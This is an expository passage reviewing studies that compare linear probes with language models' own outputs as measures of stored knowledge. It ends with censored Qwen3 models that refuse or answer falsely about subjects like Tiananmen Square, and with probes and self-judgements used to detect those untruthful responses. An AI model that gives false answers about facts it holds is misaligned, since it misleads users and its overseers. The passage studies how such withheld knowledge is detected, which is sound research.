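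*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) looked for more ordinary explanations than concealment for cases where a probe gives the right answer and the model's output is wrong. The researchers trained linear probes on questions or claims with right and wrong answers attached, and compared them with the probabilities the models gave to those answers. The table shows the percentage of questions each method got right. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions, SciQ of science exam questions, and CREAK of true and false claims.

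| Model and method | BoolQ | SciQ | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, output | 61.8 | 76.1 | 51.1 |
| GPT2-XL, probe | 62.9 | 78.8 | 63.5 |
| GPT-J, output | 61.8 | 84.1 | 50.4 |
| GPT-J, probe | 62.5 | 88.6 | 71.0 |

These are old, weak models, and on CREAK their outputs were little better than guessing. The explanations still apply to newer ones.

Liu and colleagues sorted the disagreements by how confident the output and the probe were. In "confabulation", the output is confidently wrong while the probe has low confidence, so the probe's advantage comes from better calibration, meaning that its confidence more closely matches how often it is right. In "heterogeneity", each method is better on a different set of questions. In "deception", the probe is confidently right and the output confidently wrong, but they do not claim that the model intends to deceive anyone. Only CREAK had a significant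 number of these cases, and it also had many where the probe was wrong.

On BoolQ and SciQ, the model's output was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. For GPT-J on SciQ, a suitably weighted average of the two raised accuracy to 90.5%, higher than either alone. The two seem to use partly different information, since adding the output should not have helped if the probe simply recovered the model's knowledge.

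The researchers also fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question-answer pairs and compared the probe on the original model with the fine-tuned model's output probabilities. The probe was 1.7% more accurate on BoolQ, but the fine-tuned model was 6.9% more accurate on SciQ and 4.0% more accurate on CREAK. Much of the probe's advantage over the original model's output could therefore have come from the probe's training, since the original model had not been fine-tuned.

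### Ranking answers to the same question

A single wrong answer can't show how much a model knows about a fact, so Gekhman and colleagues use their within-question ranking measure as a definition of knowledge. If question q has a set A of correct answers and a set W of wrong ones, and a scoring method gives answer a the score S(q, a), its knowledge of the fact is

K = (number of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, w)) / (|A| × |W|)

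where a comes from A, w comes from W, and |A| and |W| are the sizes of the two sets. The full definition also averages over different wordings of the question, but the experiments used one wording. A model has "hidden knowledge" if a score computed from its hidden states has a higher average K than any score computed from its output probabilities.

Familiarity can't raise K, because both answers in a pair belong to the same question. Suppose a probe's score before the sigmoid is f(q) + g(q, a), where f is how familiar the question is. In a comparison of two answers to the same question, f(q) appears on both sides and cancels:

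f(q) + g(q, a) > f(q) + g(q, w) exactly when g(q, a) > g(q, w)

A probe that detected only familiarity would give both answers in every pair the same score. Ties don't count as successes, so its K would be 0. A pooled AUROC also compares answers to different questions, where the familiarity term f doesn't cancel and can account for most of the measured separation between correct and incorrect answers.

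Gekhman and colleagues generated a greedy answer and 1,000 samples at temperature 1 for each of about 1,700 questions to find plausible wrong answers. They added the reference answer for the 64% of questions where the model had not produced it. They ranked the candidates by likelihood, by length-normalised likelihood and by "P(True)", which is the probability that the model, when asked whether a proposed answer is correct, replies that it is. They also scored the candidates from the model's hidden states, using their probe trained on known questions.

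For the question about the maker of the Volvo B58 bus, Gemma 2 9B's scores were:

| Answer | Label | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | correct | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | correct | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | wrong | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | wrong | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | wrong | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | wrong | near 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Likelihood ranks three of them correctly, P(True) five and the probe all eight, so the probe has a K of 1. But all its scores are below 0.5, so with the usual cutoff it would classify every answer as wrong, including "Volvo Buses". A perfect K therefore doesn't mean that a probe can identify a correct answer without comparing it to others.

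### Correct answers that the model never produced

The probe had a higher average K than any of the output scores for all three models and all four types of question. Its K was on average 40% higher than that of the best output score, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama 3 8B. These are relative differences, so a rise from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40%.

P(True) was the best output score in every case, so models were better at recognising correct answers than their probability of generating them would suggest. Some knowledge that looks hidden during generation can be measured by forcing the right answer and asking the model about it. This was especially true of Llama, for which P(True) came fairly close to the probe.

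For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. In 9% of all questions, the model never sampled the reference answer, but the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate. Gekhman and colleagues also applied a stricter test, which required that the model had sampled no correct answer in any wording and gave the reference answer a likelihood below 0.01. On average, 7.2% of the questions passed.

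Luck is an unlikely explanation. The researchers' figures imply that each model had over 200 candidate answers per question about spouses, so a random ranking would seldom put the right one first.

The form of the answers is a more serious concern. The correct answers in the probe's training data all matched a reference answer exactly, while the wrong ones were high-temperature samples, which may have been less tidy. The answers added to the test were also reference answers, so a probe that had partly learned to prefer the dataset's way of writing names would tend to rank them highly. That preference can't fully explain the results, since many wrong candidates, such as "BMW", are also tidy names. One could test for it by adding a wrong answer, taken from the reference answers to another question of the same type, and counting how often the probe ranked it first.

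Gekhman and colleagues also used the scores to choose an answer. The table gives the percentage of questions each method answered correctly.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 |
| Most likely sampled answer | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 |
| Sampled answer with the best probe score | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 |
| Best probe score, with the reference answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 |

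The last row shows how much depends on having the right answer in the list. Its method is impractical because someone must already know the answer. Gemma had the largest gap in K but gained the least from the probe in both of the last two rows. K counts every pair, including those with wrong answers far down the list, whereas choosing an answer depends only on which one ranks first. A large gap in K therefore doesn't mean a probe can recover many more facts.

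### Stored knowledge or a better-trained reader

The comparison between the probe and the output scores is somewhat uneven because the probe was trained on 4,000 labeled answers, while likelihood and P(True) had no training for the task. Liu and colleagues' experiment with GPT2-XL suggests that training the output could narrow the gap or even reverse it.

The probe can't have learned the test facts from its training data, because Gekhman and colleagues removed overlapping questions. It has only a few thousand weights and isn't given the text, so it can't look up who married whom. If it ranks the right spouse first, the information linking the two people must already be in the hidden state, and training only taught the probe where to find it.

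But the information need not be a stored copy of the fact. In an example from outside truth probing, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (*Revealing economic facts*, 2025) had language models complete sentences such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was" and trained a linear model to predict the number from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. For well-known statistics such as population, the number Llama 3 8B wrote was at least as accurate as the linear model's prediction. For obscure ones, such as the share of mortgages at least 90 days overdue, the linear model was much more accurate. A few dozen labeled examples were usually enough to train it.

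The researchers conclude that the models contain knowledge that does not appear in their answers. However, for data on US companies, the linear model did about as well on most variables when the prompt contained only the company's name. The hidden state may hold a general profile of the company, including its size and industry, and the linear model may learn from the labels how to turn this profile into an estimate. In that case, the language model would never have made the estimate itself.

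A truth probe could similarly use a person's nationality, profession and period to reject most of the proposed spouses, even if the model hasn't stored the marriage. This would raise K because the probe would get many easy pairs right. But it would less often rank the correct spouse above 200 other candidates, many of which the model suggested because they fit the same profile. The 9% result is therefore better evidence of stored facts than the 40% gap, unless the form of the reference answers explains that result.

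A fairer test would be to fine-tune the model's P(True) output on the same 4,000 answers as the probe, then compare the two on new facts. If the probe kept its lead, the hidden states would seem to contain knowledge that the output can't easily use. If the lead disappeared, the model would still have had the information, but fine-tuning would extract it as well as the probe does.

### Models that withhold facts

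The models in these experiments either made ordinary mistakes or were trained to answer wrongly for a study. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) instead uses models whose developers had trained them to avoid certain facts. Qwen3 models from China often refuse to answer questions about subjects like the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, or answer falsely. They sometimes answer correctly, so they must have stored at least some of the facts.

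The researchers tested two models on 90 questions about such subjects. They labeled responses as truthful or untruthful by comparing them with a list of checked facts, and excluded responses on which their measures disagreed. They then tried to distinguish truthful responses from untruthful ones, both by using a linear probe and by asking the model itself.

The probe was trained on 306 pairs of forced answers, which included neither the censored subjects nor the models' own answers. Both answers in a pair made the same true statement, such as that the blue whale is the world's largest mammal, but the user had asked for accurate information in one case and false information in the other. The labels recorded what the user had asked for. Since the statement was identical, its truth could not distinguish the two answers, and the probe had to use some effect of the instruction on the hidden states.

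The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the percentages correct on truthful and untruthful responses. Guessing scores 50%.

| Method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 71.3 | 82.7 |
| Model judges the response as if another model wrote it | 86.3 | 83.2 |
| Model is asked whether its last response was inaccurate or biased | 75.3 | 34.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini judges the response | 91.8 | 96.3 |

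The probe did about as well as the smaller model's own judgement but much worse than the larger model's. On the larger model, Qwen3-32B, it flagged 86% of the untruthful responses but also 43% of the truthful ones. On the smaller model, it flagged 69% of the untruthful responses and 3% of the truthful ones, although the standard errors suggest that there were only about 30 truthful responses to test.

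The probe's results on TruthfulQA cast doubt on Casademunt and colleagues' reading of its success as further evidence that the models represent whether their censored statements are true. When they forced a right or a wrong answer after each question, the probe's AUROC was 0.61 for the larger model and 0.53 for the smaller one, close to guessing. A general truth detector should have done better, so the probe may be responding to signs that the model is following an instruction to mislead, or to the evasive, official tone of many censored responses. Von Klinski and colleagues' test of a similar probe also suggests that this kind of training doesn't isolate truth. That probe ranked false answers above true ones when the prompt made the false ones more likely.

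The models' own judgements are stronger evidence of unstated knowledge. The larger model could usually identify its false responses when they were presented as someone else's, so the relevant knowledge could affect its output and was not only detectable by a probe. In Gekhman and colleagues' results, by contrast, the probe ranked answers better than P(True) did. One possible reason for the difference is that censorship training changes what a model says about a subject more than how it judges a text about it, whereas a weakly learned fact, such as whom someone married, is hard for a model to recognise in any format.

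Detecting a false response doesn't recover the missing fact. Casademunt and colleagues' list of more than 1,500 checked facts would allow a more direct test. A researcher could write a plausible false version of each fact, teacher-force both versions after the question, and measure how often the probe and P(True) each score the true one higher. The researcher could also train a second probe on ordinary facts in the same paired format, to see whether it identifies the censored facts more reliably than a probe trained on instructions to deceive.
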